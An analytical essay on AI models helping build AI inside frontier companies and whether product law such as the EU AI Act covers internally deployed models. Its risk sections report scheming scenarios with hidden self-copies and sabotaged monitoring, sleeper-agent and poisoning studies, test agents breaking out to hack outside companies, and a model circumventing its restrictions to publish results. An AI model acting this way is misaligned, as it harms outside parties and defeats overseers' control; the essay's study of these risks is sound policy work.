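# Automated AI research inside AI companies and the reach of product regulation

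## How AI models help build AI models, and when product law applies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use existing models to help build new ones. The existing models write code, run experiments, prepare training data and grade the output of newer models. Researchers call this AI research automation, a term that covers everything from a coding assistant to a hypothetical system that designs its own successor. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI*, based on a workshop of company researchers, officials and academics, that developers often use a new model in their own research before releasing it. The idea behind AI research automation dates back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

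Product regulation imposes duties that begin when somebody sells, releases or first uses a product. It has little to apply to when a model stays inside the company that made it, because such a model has no buyer, price or launch date. If the largest gains in AI come from models used this way, can product regulation still govern those gains? If not, what event inside a company could trigger a binding duty, and who outside the company would know that it had happened?

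### From raw text to a released model

A frontier model starts as a large neural network whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This can take many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The pretrained model can draw on a great deal of information but is still a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a bug, and a grader scores the attempt. The training procedure then makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. The task, the tools for doing it and the grader together make up an "environment", and a developer needs many of them.

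Evaluation is supposed to come next. Staff measure what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and how reliably it follows instructions. The developer releases the model by giving customers access through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download.

Real projects are messier than this. Developers evaluate half-trained models, resume training, and run many small experiments to plan the expensive runs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) catalogues more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. While drafting it, the research institute considered sorting the tasks by training stage but dropped the idea, since writing experiment code, for example, would have appeared under every stage.

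### Where an existing model can help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) follows the research cycle, in which researchers come up with ideas, rank them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. Existing models can help at any of these stages, though they began helping with some much sooner than others.

AI models first helped build other AI models by writing code, partly because of how AI research works. RAND, an American research institute, observed in October 2024 that AI advances mostly by experiment and only a little by theory, and that many of the tasks in an experiment have a clear specification and a measurable result. An engineer can give such a task to a model, then check whether the program runs and how fast.

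AI models also help produce training data, though this role is less obvious. Developers use language models at very large scale to filter training text and grade solutions to problems. They also use them to build training environments. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made by hand. A person can in principle read code that a model wrote, but when an older model decides which answers earn a reward, its judgement passes into the newer model's parameters, where nobody can simply read it.

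AI models also help keep experiments running. Large training runs fail in odd ways, and the people who monitor them rely on rules of thumb and quick interventions. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days. Anthropic chose this success story itself, so it illustrates the kind of work involved but is weak evidence of average performance.

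Models also help interpret results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs. AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) write test scenarios for new models, then summarise and filter the findings, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. There is less evidence that models help choose what to research. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases predicted this better than human experts. Choosing between ideas that people have already written down does not show that a system can come up with good ones.

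### Tool, worker, research director

How much of the work a model takes over matters as much as which part it takes over. Anthropic compares the progression to an employee's career. A new hire gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. Later, the same person gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out how to reach it. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. AI used as a tool, with a person directing it, is at or below the new hire's level. At the middle level, AI completes whole tasks while a person supervises. At the top level, it would set the research agenda.

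Epoch AI's catalogue assigns scores to some of these levels of AI involvement. A task scores 0 if AI adds nothing and 2 if AI speeds up parts of it while a person drives and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person corrects and approves. At 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own reporting, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the company's figures for its AI research work in August 2026 as 26% at level 4 and nothing at level 5.

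An AI system could score highly on every task without having chosen any of the tasks. Other scales reserve their top level for AI that makes that choice. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, the fourth of five levels describes AI that plans, executes and revises work within objectives that people have defined, and the fifth describes AI that also identifies the objectives. "Level 4" therefore means roughly the same on both scales, but "level 5" does not quite. Nine core contributors to the project rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of development work, and the assigned levels ranged from the second to the fourth, depending on the task. A single number for a whole laboratory therefore hides a lot of variation on either scale.

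An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 falls close to the line between AI completing a research task and AI deciding what a laboratory should work on. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents were still completing a task, though a very large one. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

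Pistillo and colleagues also draw a distinction, useful for legal analysis, between setting a direction and authorising a step whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run, the deployment of a model or a loosening of oversight. They read public sources as showing that, in November 2026, people still set the higher-level directions and authorised the consequential steps. They add that company-wide averages can mislead, because people may take part in most of a company's work while AI leads every task in one line of research.

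The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used for different degrees of automation. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which no company claims to have achieved. Others apply it to any process, including current practice, in which models help build better models that then help in turn, even if people remain involved.

### Internal deployment, testing and release

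Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, without giving outsiders access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, where a tool exists but does not yet operate, and from external deployment to customers or the public. It also differs from testing, because an engineer who asks a model to rewrite a data pipeline is trying to get that work done rather than learn about the model.

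In practice, evaluating a model can overlap with using it internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic as saying that late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, it deployed several snapshots of the model for provisional internal use and evaluation at the same time, and that more and more staff adopted them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Internal deployment can also be permanent, if a company never releases the model, and it need not involve research, since a legal department can use an unreleased model too.

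The internal version of a model may behave quite differently from the one customers eventually get. The customer version is trained to refuse some requests and comes with content filters and metered access. Kwon and Casper note that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that a company can give an internal system the power to change experimental code or launch training runs. The company can also keep retraining that system without declaring a new version.

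In 2025, most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones. Investors and customers reward a visible lead, so hiding a better model costs money. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the non-profit Forethought, agreed that this was true for the time being. But he expected the incentive to release models to weaken once internal models drove most research progress, because a company might then gain more by keeping a model from its rivals than by selling it.

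### How product regulation finds its object

Product law sensibly applies only once a product is sold or released. That event gives a regulator an identifiable maker, version and date, and it is also when people outside the company start to bear the risk. A kettle with bad wiring in a workshop endangers a few employees, whom workplace law protects, but once it is in a shop it endangers the public.

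Releasing a product also produces information that the regulator does not have to gather itself. Users complain, outside researchers test the product, journalists write about it and competitors check its maker's claims. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of this information, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They trace the gap to assumptions that AI rules have inherited from product markets: that development ends before deployment begins, that the risk comes from external use, and that duties should therefore apply when a product enters the market.

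Law can also regulate a company's internal activities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they have anything to sell. RAND suggested in a 2024 commentary that governments might need to oversee the internal use of AI in research as well as its external deployment. Some AI statutes, including California's, mention a developer's own use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment.

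### An invented example: model A and model B

Suppose a company finishes training model A in January and never sells it. The company uses A to help build model B, which is ready in June, and releases B in September. The regulator acts only on releases, and it has no inspectors and no right to ask questions before a release.

| Date | Inside the company | What the regulator sees | What the regulator misses |
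|---|---|---|---|
| January | Model A finishes training. The company keeps it in-house. | Nothing | The company has a new best model. |
| February to May | A writes training code for B, filters B's pretraining text and grades B's reinforcement-learning tasks. | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | What A may do without approval, how often people check its work, and whether research has sped up |
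| June | Model B finishes training. Staff start using it to help build model C. | Nothing | B is already at work, five months after A was ready. |
| September | The company releases B, with a report on its abilities and safety tests. | B, the report, and soon the findings of users and outside researchers | A's part in making B, three months of B's internal use, and the state of C |

When the company releases B in September, outsiders get plenty of information, nearly all of it about B. Pistillo and colleagues observe that model reports cover individual models at public release and leave out how a company organises its research or how much of it agents perform. Outsiders also can't tell from release dates how fast development is going. If the company's previous release came the September before, an outsider comparing launch dates would see a twelve-month gap and might conclude that nothing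 has accelerated, even though the step from A to B took five months inside the company. The company need not have hidden anything on purpose; it may have held B back over the summer because it lacked the chips to serve customers.

The regulator may not have missed anything it needed. A car inspector can ignore the lathe that shaped a brake disc, because a test of the finished disc shows whether it will hold. Likewise, if tests of B in September reveal everything dangerous about B, A's role in building it doesn't matter to B's customers. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that the tests are so good, since models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Even a perfect test of B would not have covered what A could do with access to the company's systems in March.

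Moving the trigger from release to first use would bring the duty forward to February. The regulator would then depend on the company, or someone else with access, to report that first use. Access also has limits. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its outside assessors found most informative.

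## The case that internal AI research is a serious risk outside regulators' view

In the example of models A and B, the regulator learned almost nothing between January and September. Several researchers at safety organisations, universities and policy institutes think the most serious harm could happen in months like those. Put together from their writings, the argument runs:

1. Developers use their best models inside the company first, and may never release some of them.
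2. Inside the company, those models have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public version would.
3. Their work includes building the next models, so they can shape their successors.
4. If each model speeds up work on the next, gains can compound before the company releases anything.
5. Rules whose duties begin at release therefore come too late.

"Too late" covers two claims. The first is that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house, which requires only early use and loose safeguards. The second is that models may improve one another for several generations before a regulator sees any of them, which requires everything on the list. The events of 2026 support the first claim fairly well, but the second still rests mostly on reasoning.

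### Early use and wide permissions

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make this case most fully in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research. They found only scattered public evidence of how long companies keep models in-house. Besides GPT-4's six months, they cite Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI seems to have held Voice Engine back out of caution, which Stix and colleagues commend, so keeping a model in-house for a long time isn't in itself a sign of bad behaviour.

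Like Tom Davidson of Forethought, they expect companies to keep more models in-house once the research those models do is worth more than selling access to them. They imagine a model that gives a company with a few hundred AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable workers, the equivalent of tens of millions.

Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence about what companies let internal models do, so they openly speculated about safeguards and permissions, reasoning from companies' incentives. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and a company has less reason to invest in them when only its own staff use the model. A model doing research would also need to read the company's code, use its computing clusters and write code for future models. To save time, the company might let it merge and run that code without waiting for an engineer. A model with all these permissions could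 in principle alter the tools that monitor it or the training of its successor.

In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues state that AI systems doing research inside laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. They say this is already a security problem, even if the models have no goals of their own. An attacker who compromised one research agent could use it to subtly influence later models, much as a bribed engineer could. They add that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, so the problem they describe arises under today's partial automation.

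A few corrupted training examples can change a model's behavior, and flaws planted in a model can be hard to find. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, cites a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 bad examples to its training data. It also cites researchers who in 2024 built "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. People planted the flaws deliberately in both cases, so the experiments don't show whether a model could or would plant one in its successor.

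In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors thought it plausible that agents working inside these companies could have launched, and had reason to launch, a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge. This judgement is about starting a small deployment, so it is weaker than evidence that agents could have kept one going.

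### Why testing before release isn't enough

In January 2025, developers' safety policies focused mostly on testing before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still on the developer's servers.

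The most straightforward danger is theft. A criminal or foreign government that steals a model's parameters can use them whether or not the company finishes its tests. Stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company stores the parameters. Companies do lose control of internal systems. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

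METR also warned that employees could secretly misuse a model, and that an agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. The agent might do this during training, before anyone had scheduled a release test. METR therefore asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure their models earlier, and to publish how they decide when to go ahead. It still supported testing before release, which it considered probably necessary and able to prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers.

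Those dangers would exist even at a company that never used AI for research. On research in particular, Kwon and Casper argue that people should care about internal deployment even if every product on sale is safe, because it is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". Decisions about internal models affect which products exist later and how soon they arrive, and no outside observer can examine those decisions. Ordinary checks are also poorly suited to this work. An internal system may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs, so an audit of any one part can miss a risk that comes from the parts working together.

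Internal AI research shapes a company's later products, which gives the public a good reason to want information about it. That influence alone isn't a reason to expect harm, since a company's choice of programming language also shapes its products. For the influence to be dangerous, internal models would have to pass on something harmful, speed up development beyond what others can prepare for, or give their owner power that nobody can check.

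### A misaligned system in the research pipeline

An AI system is misaligned if its goals, and so its behaviour, differ from what its developers intended. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming", in which a system pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. In their hypothetical example, a company gives a highly capable system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. The system then runs into obstacles, such as lengthy ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective.

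Working around the obstacles gets more research done, so the company's training process keeps rewarding it. Over time, the system learns to acquire resources and evade oversight across tasks. It might make hidden copies of itself, weaken the monitoring, or sabotage the safety research that could have exposed it. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running in thousands of places across the company.

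Each step in this scenario is uncertain. Training would have to reward evasion without anyone noticing, and the system would have to keep up a consistent deception for a long time. In 2025, Stix and colleagues cited experiments in which models had schemed, but only incompetently and in controlled settings. They present the idea that difficult long-term goals lead systems to seek power as a hypothesis. Automated research makes the scenario more worrying because it gives the system the access it would need and leaves people less time to notice.

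Stix and colleagues illustrate the lost time with a calculation. Suppose that better algorithms normally let a developer match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. Algorithmic efficiency then grows by a factor of 3 each year, or 3<sup>t</sup> after t years. Suppose also that automated AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9. The company makes a normal year's progress when 9<sup>t</sup> = 3, so t = ½, or six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but a company that does a year's work in six months has only doubled its speed. Tripling the speed would mean a yearly factor of 27 and a normal year's progress in four months.

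With the factor at 9, a company would make sixteen months of progress, at the old pace, in the eight months between finishing model A and releasing model B. That would matter to a regulator who sees only releases. It would become a runaway process only if each new model raised the factor again, and researchers disagree about whether that would happen.

### Power inside one company

In the other scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company, or a small group within it, keeps control of the AI and gains a dangerous amount of power over everyone else.

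Outsiders have so far followed AI progress partly by watching how much hardware companies buy. If a burst of progress came almost entirely from better software, the company would need little new hardware, and outsiders would have no obvious warning. The company could then run huge numbers of AI workers around the clock and outcompete firms staffed by people in almost any industry. Employees normally put some limit on what a company can do because they can strike or refuse, but AI workers could be trained not to. Regulators might also be unable to investigate as quickly as the company made decisions.

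The most extreme version of this risk is a coup. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom might refuse to take part or might expose the plot. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have sole access to their company's next model. They use it to plan operations and produce persuasive messages, work that would once have required a large staff. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower, unintended route, in which a government comes to depend on one company's AI for its most important work.

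This scenario requires a very large lead from software alone, and the people who know about the lead would have to keep quiet. But unlike the scenario with a misaligned system, it could happen even if the AI worked exactly as its owners intended and passed every safety test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained full administrative control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Investigators from METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000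 messages and files, and that 700 had joined the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an account by FIE-UNDEF, an Argentine university.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers, though nobody knew at the time whose it was, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

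OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For about six weeks, people inside OpenAI knew something that would have mattered a great deal to Hugging Face. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company commissioned an independent review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

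The model that did most of the work was an internal-only research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to the company's 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026). Regulators therefore had no release date to wait for. The Next Web suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model.

### The breaches Anthropic found in its own records

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, code that a model had written ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach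 had not noticed the break-ins.

OpenAI's agents had found their own way onto the internet. Claude's test environment was online by mistake, although the prompt said it had no internet access. The models largely treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that its target was real, whereas a newer internal research model stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the new total at four incidents, all in evaluations that the same outside partner had built.

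Testers outside the companies can have similar accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported one on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

These incidents all arose in evaluations of hacking ability, not in automated AI research. The testers had deliberately reduced or removed safeguards to measure what the models could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Anthropic's test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems. An agent that rewrites training code works under quite different instructions, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often such an agent would misbehave. They are no evidence that a model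 has corrupted its successor or that progress has begun to compound.

The incidents do show that a model can harm outsiders before release, even at a company that is trying to contain it, and that the company may be slow to find out. OpenAI found out six days after the attack ended, while Anthropic took about three months and might have taken longer without OpenAI's announcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's alert, says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do mean that the risk is no longer hypothetical. According to Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking, suspects that other companies have had incidents they missed or kept quiet about,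 which is possible but unconfirmed.

### A case closer to everyday research

OpenAI had described a less dramatic problem on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff limited access to an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

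In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked a model to do a small piece of AI research, which was to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and made one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark, later built on it too. The leak was harmless, though it in effect gave some of OpenAI's research to its competitors.

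After this and other failures, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that careful internal use reveals problems that no fixed set of tests would. This fairly answers the worry that models deployed internally run unsupervised. But it also means that OpenAI was experimenting by using the model internally, and that outsiders learned the results when OpenAI chose to publish them. OpenAI has since acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

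### Would the need for revenue force an early release?

Hiding a better model costs a company money. Most of the researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 estimated that internal models were only one release ahead of public ones. If that remains true, companies won't have time to build up a secret lead of several generations.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the need for revenue will keep forcing companies to sell their best models. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it would presumably keep every earlier model to itself. A simpler reply is that even a company that needs revenue can sell a good model that isn't its best. It could sell model B while model C works on the next generation, and OpenAI was selling other models while it tested the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

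Early release also does not prevent harm that happens within three days, but it does limit compounding. Developers could build and replace several generations of models out of public view only if they built each generation much faster than they do now or held models back for much longer. Forcing them to release sooner could still be a bad remedy. AI Frontiers points out that the internal period gives developers time for safety testing, and could give security firms time to find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the model.

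### Would rules on the released successor catch the danger?

The comparison with the car inspector and the lathe suggests another objection, that testing model B is enough, whatever model A did to build it. This is true of any flaw B inherits from A that a test can detect. A strict test at release may also encourage care earlier on, since a company whose model fails has wasted an expensive training run.

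The objection fails for harm that occurs before the test. A rule on released models would not have protected Hugging Face in July, and someone who steals model A is not going to submit it for testing. The objection is also weaker for flaws that are hard to detect, as the sleeper-agent experiments suggest. AI agents already help test new models. If model A helps test model B, a flaw in A could affect both B and the test meant to find it. A developer could reduce this risk by having people, or an unrelated model, write and grade the tests.

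Rules on the successor model offer the least protection against a concentration of power. A company could release a safe and useful model every year while a few executives used a much better one that they never intended to sell. The regulator would test the released model and correctly find nothing wrong with it.

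## The case that existing law already covers internal use

The regulator in the example of models A and B could act only on releases, but actual laws on frontier AI are broader. The EU AI Act applies to some AI systems that a company supplies for its own use. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries, and New York has adopted much the same duties. If these laws mean what they appear to, officials already have some authority over models like A but have had little practice using it.

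California's law supports this view more clearly than the EU's. In the EU, the answer depends on a handful of definitions and on a few sentences in the Act's preamble that support different conclusions.

### How the EU AI Act could reach model A

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with whatever lets it act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there. For general-purpose models, the same article refers only to placing them on the market. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo, who sets out the case for this reading in detail, adds that the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and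 customers as users.

In January, A is only a model. In February, the company connects A to its own code, data and computing cluster and tells staff to start using it. A is now part of a system. If some of those staff work in Dublin, the company has supplied that system for its own use in the Union, and so has put it into service even though it has sold nothing.

The company may well be American and run A on servers in California. Article 2(1)(b) could still apply to its European office, because it covers anyone in the Union who uses an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when somebody uses their system's output in the Union, so it might apply if A finds a better training method in California and engineers in Paris use it. A company that kept A and all its output out of Europe would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply to it. Pistillo also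 considers it unclear how courts will read "in the Union".

Bringing A's system within the Act does little to address the dangers in question, because the relevant duties apply to models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, as a frontier model's almost certainly would. Its provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. For A, the notice could be due before training finished. But the FAQ describes the notice as applying to models that a company is going to place on the EU market, so a company that never meant to sell A might not send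 one.

Under Recital 97, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its articles.) On Pistillo's reading, the company therefore places A on the market in February by connecting A to its tools, and the duties on models then apply. He also argues that the Act's purpose supports this reading, because covering internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose ones would leave the stronger systems unregulated.

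A more direct argument is that "placing on the market" already includes supplying a model for use in the company's own business. Pistillo finds this less persuasive because it would leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

### "Purely internal processes"

Under the next sentence of Recital 97, the obligations on models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo discusses this sentence only in a footnote, but it is probably the best text a company can cite to argue that A falls outside the Act.

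The Commission has turned the exemption into a test of when internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Under its FAQ, which summarises guidelines from July 2025, it counts if the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites the guidelines' example of a model "used for internal processes" to support the wide reading, but leaves out these conditions.

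The company could argue that A's work isn't essential for providing B, because customers receive B, A plays no part in serving them, and engineers could have done the same work, though more slowly. A regulator could reply that B wouldn't exist in its present form without A's code, data filtering and grading. The regulator seems to have the better argument, and it gets stronger as A does more of the research.

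But if the company uses A to build B and B to build C, and sells neither B nor C, A's work isn't essential to any product. The exemption therefore applies most clearly to the case that worries people most, in which several generations of models improve one another in private. An internal model that ranked users' posts or analysed their data would more easily fall outside the exemption, because it would plainly affect people's rights.

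The recital then provides, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence directly follows the exemption, a regulator could read it as excluding the most capable models from the exemption. A company would answer that no obligation is "relevant" to a model it hasn't placed on the market. Either reading is possible, but the drafters can't have meant both the exemption's "in any case" and this sentence's "always" literally for an internal model with systemic risk.

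Pistillo cites decisions of the EU's Court of Justice under which a recital, part of a law's preamble, can help explain an article but can't override it. That weakens both sides' arguments, because the sentence that counts a built-in model as on the market and the sentence that exempts internal processes both appear only in the recital.

Article 3(63), which is binding, excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market. If this exclusion covers only unfinished prototypes, it doesn't affect A, a finished model doing real work. If it also covers models that carry out research, A falls outside the definition unless it is already on the market. The best argument that it is comes from Recital 97.

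The European Commission's guidelines don't settle whether existing law covers internal use, because they aren't legally binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the duties on models, including through fines.

### The exemptions for research

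A company could also argue that the Act exempts research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", which at first sight describes an automated AI researcher.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department has more than one purpose. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. It exempts product-oriented research only until the company puts the resulting system into service. Under the same recital, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when somebody uses them for research. From February to May, A helps to build a commercial product, so its work looks product-oriented.

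The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. The comparison suggests classifying AI research by its scale and purpose. Deliberately training flawed models to study them, as in the sleeper-agent experiments, would count as scientific research, while finding a way to use chips more efficiently in training would count as product research.

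Pistillo admits that the comparison has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is a scientific project but is not laboratory scale. The EU's data protection law also gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, which would cover much of what a frontier developer does. A discovery from basic research may end up in the next commercial model, so even the researchers may not know which kind of work they are doing.

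Even under a broad reading of "science", A would fail the "sole purpose" test if the company also used it for anything else. The company could try to avoid this by building a separate research-only system around A. Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models, and Pistillo thinks this leaves open whether a purpose-built system could qualify when the model inside it doesn't.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The exclusion therefore covers A's training up to January. Pistillo argues that it doesn't cover what A does afterwards, because by then A is in service.

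But the same work can fall on both sides of that line. When A writes training code for B in March, the company is using A, which is in service, and developing B, which isn't. On Pistillo's reading, a regulator could ask how the company supervises A, but the company could reply that the regulator has no authority over B's development yet. The line between testing and use is also unclear in practice, as with Anthropic's snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, and a company could describe months of useful work as testing.

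### What the Code of Practice would add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign it have to do so by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to evaluate their models for it.

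Some of the Code's measures aren't tied to release. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before market placement. Under Measure 4.2, they may develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the Code covered A, the company might have to stop using it in March, long before any release. However, Measure 4.1 lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. The Code also covers only models that already fall under the Act, and whether A does depends on Recital 97.

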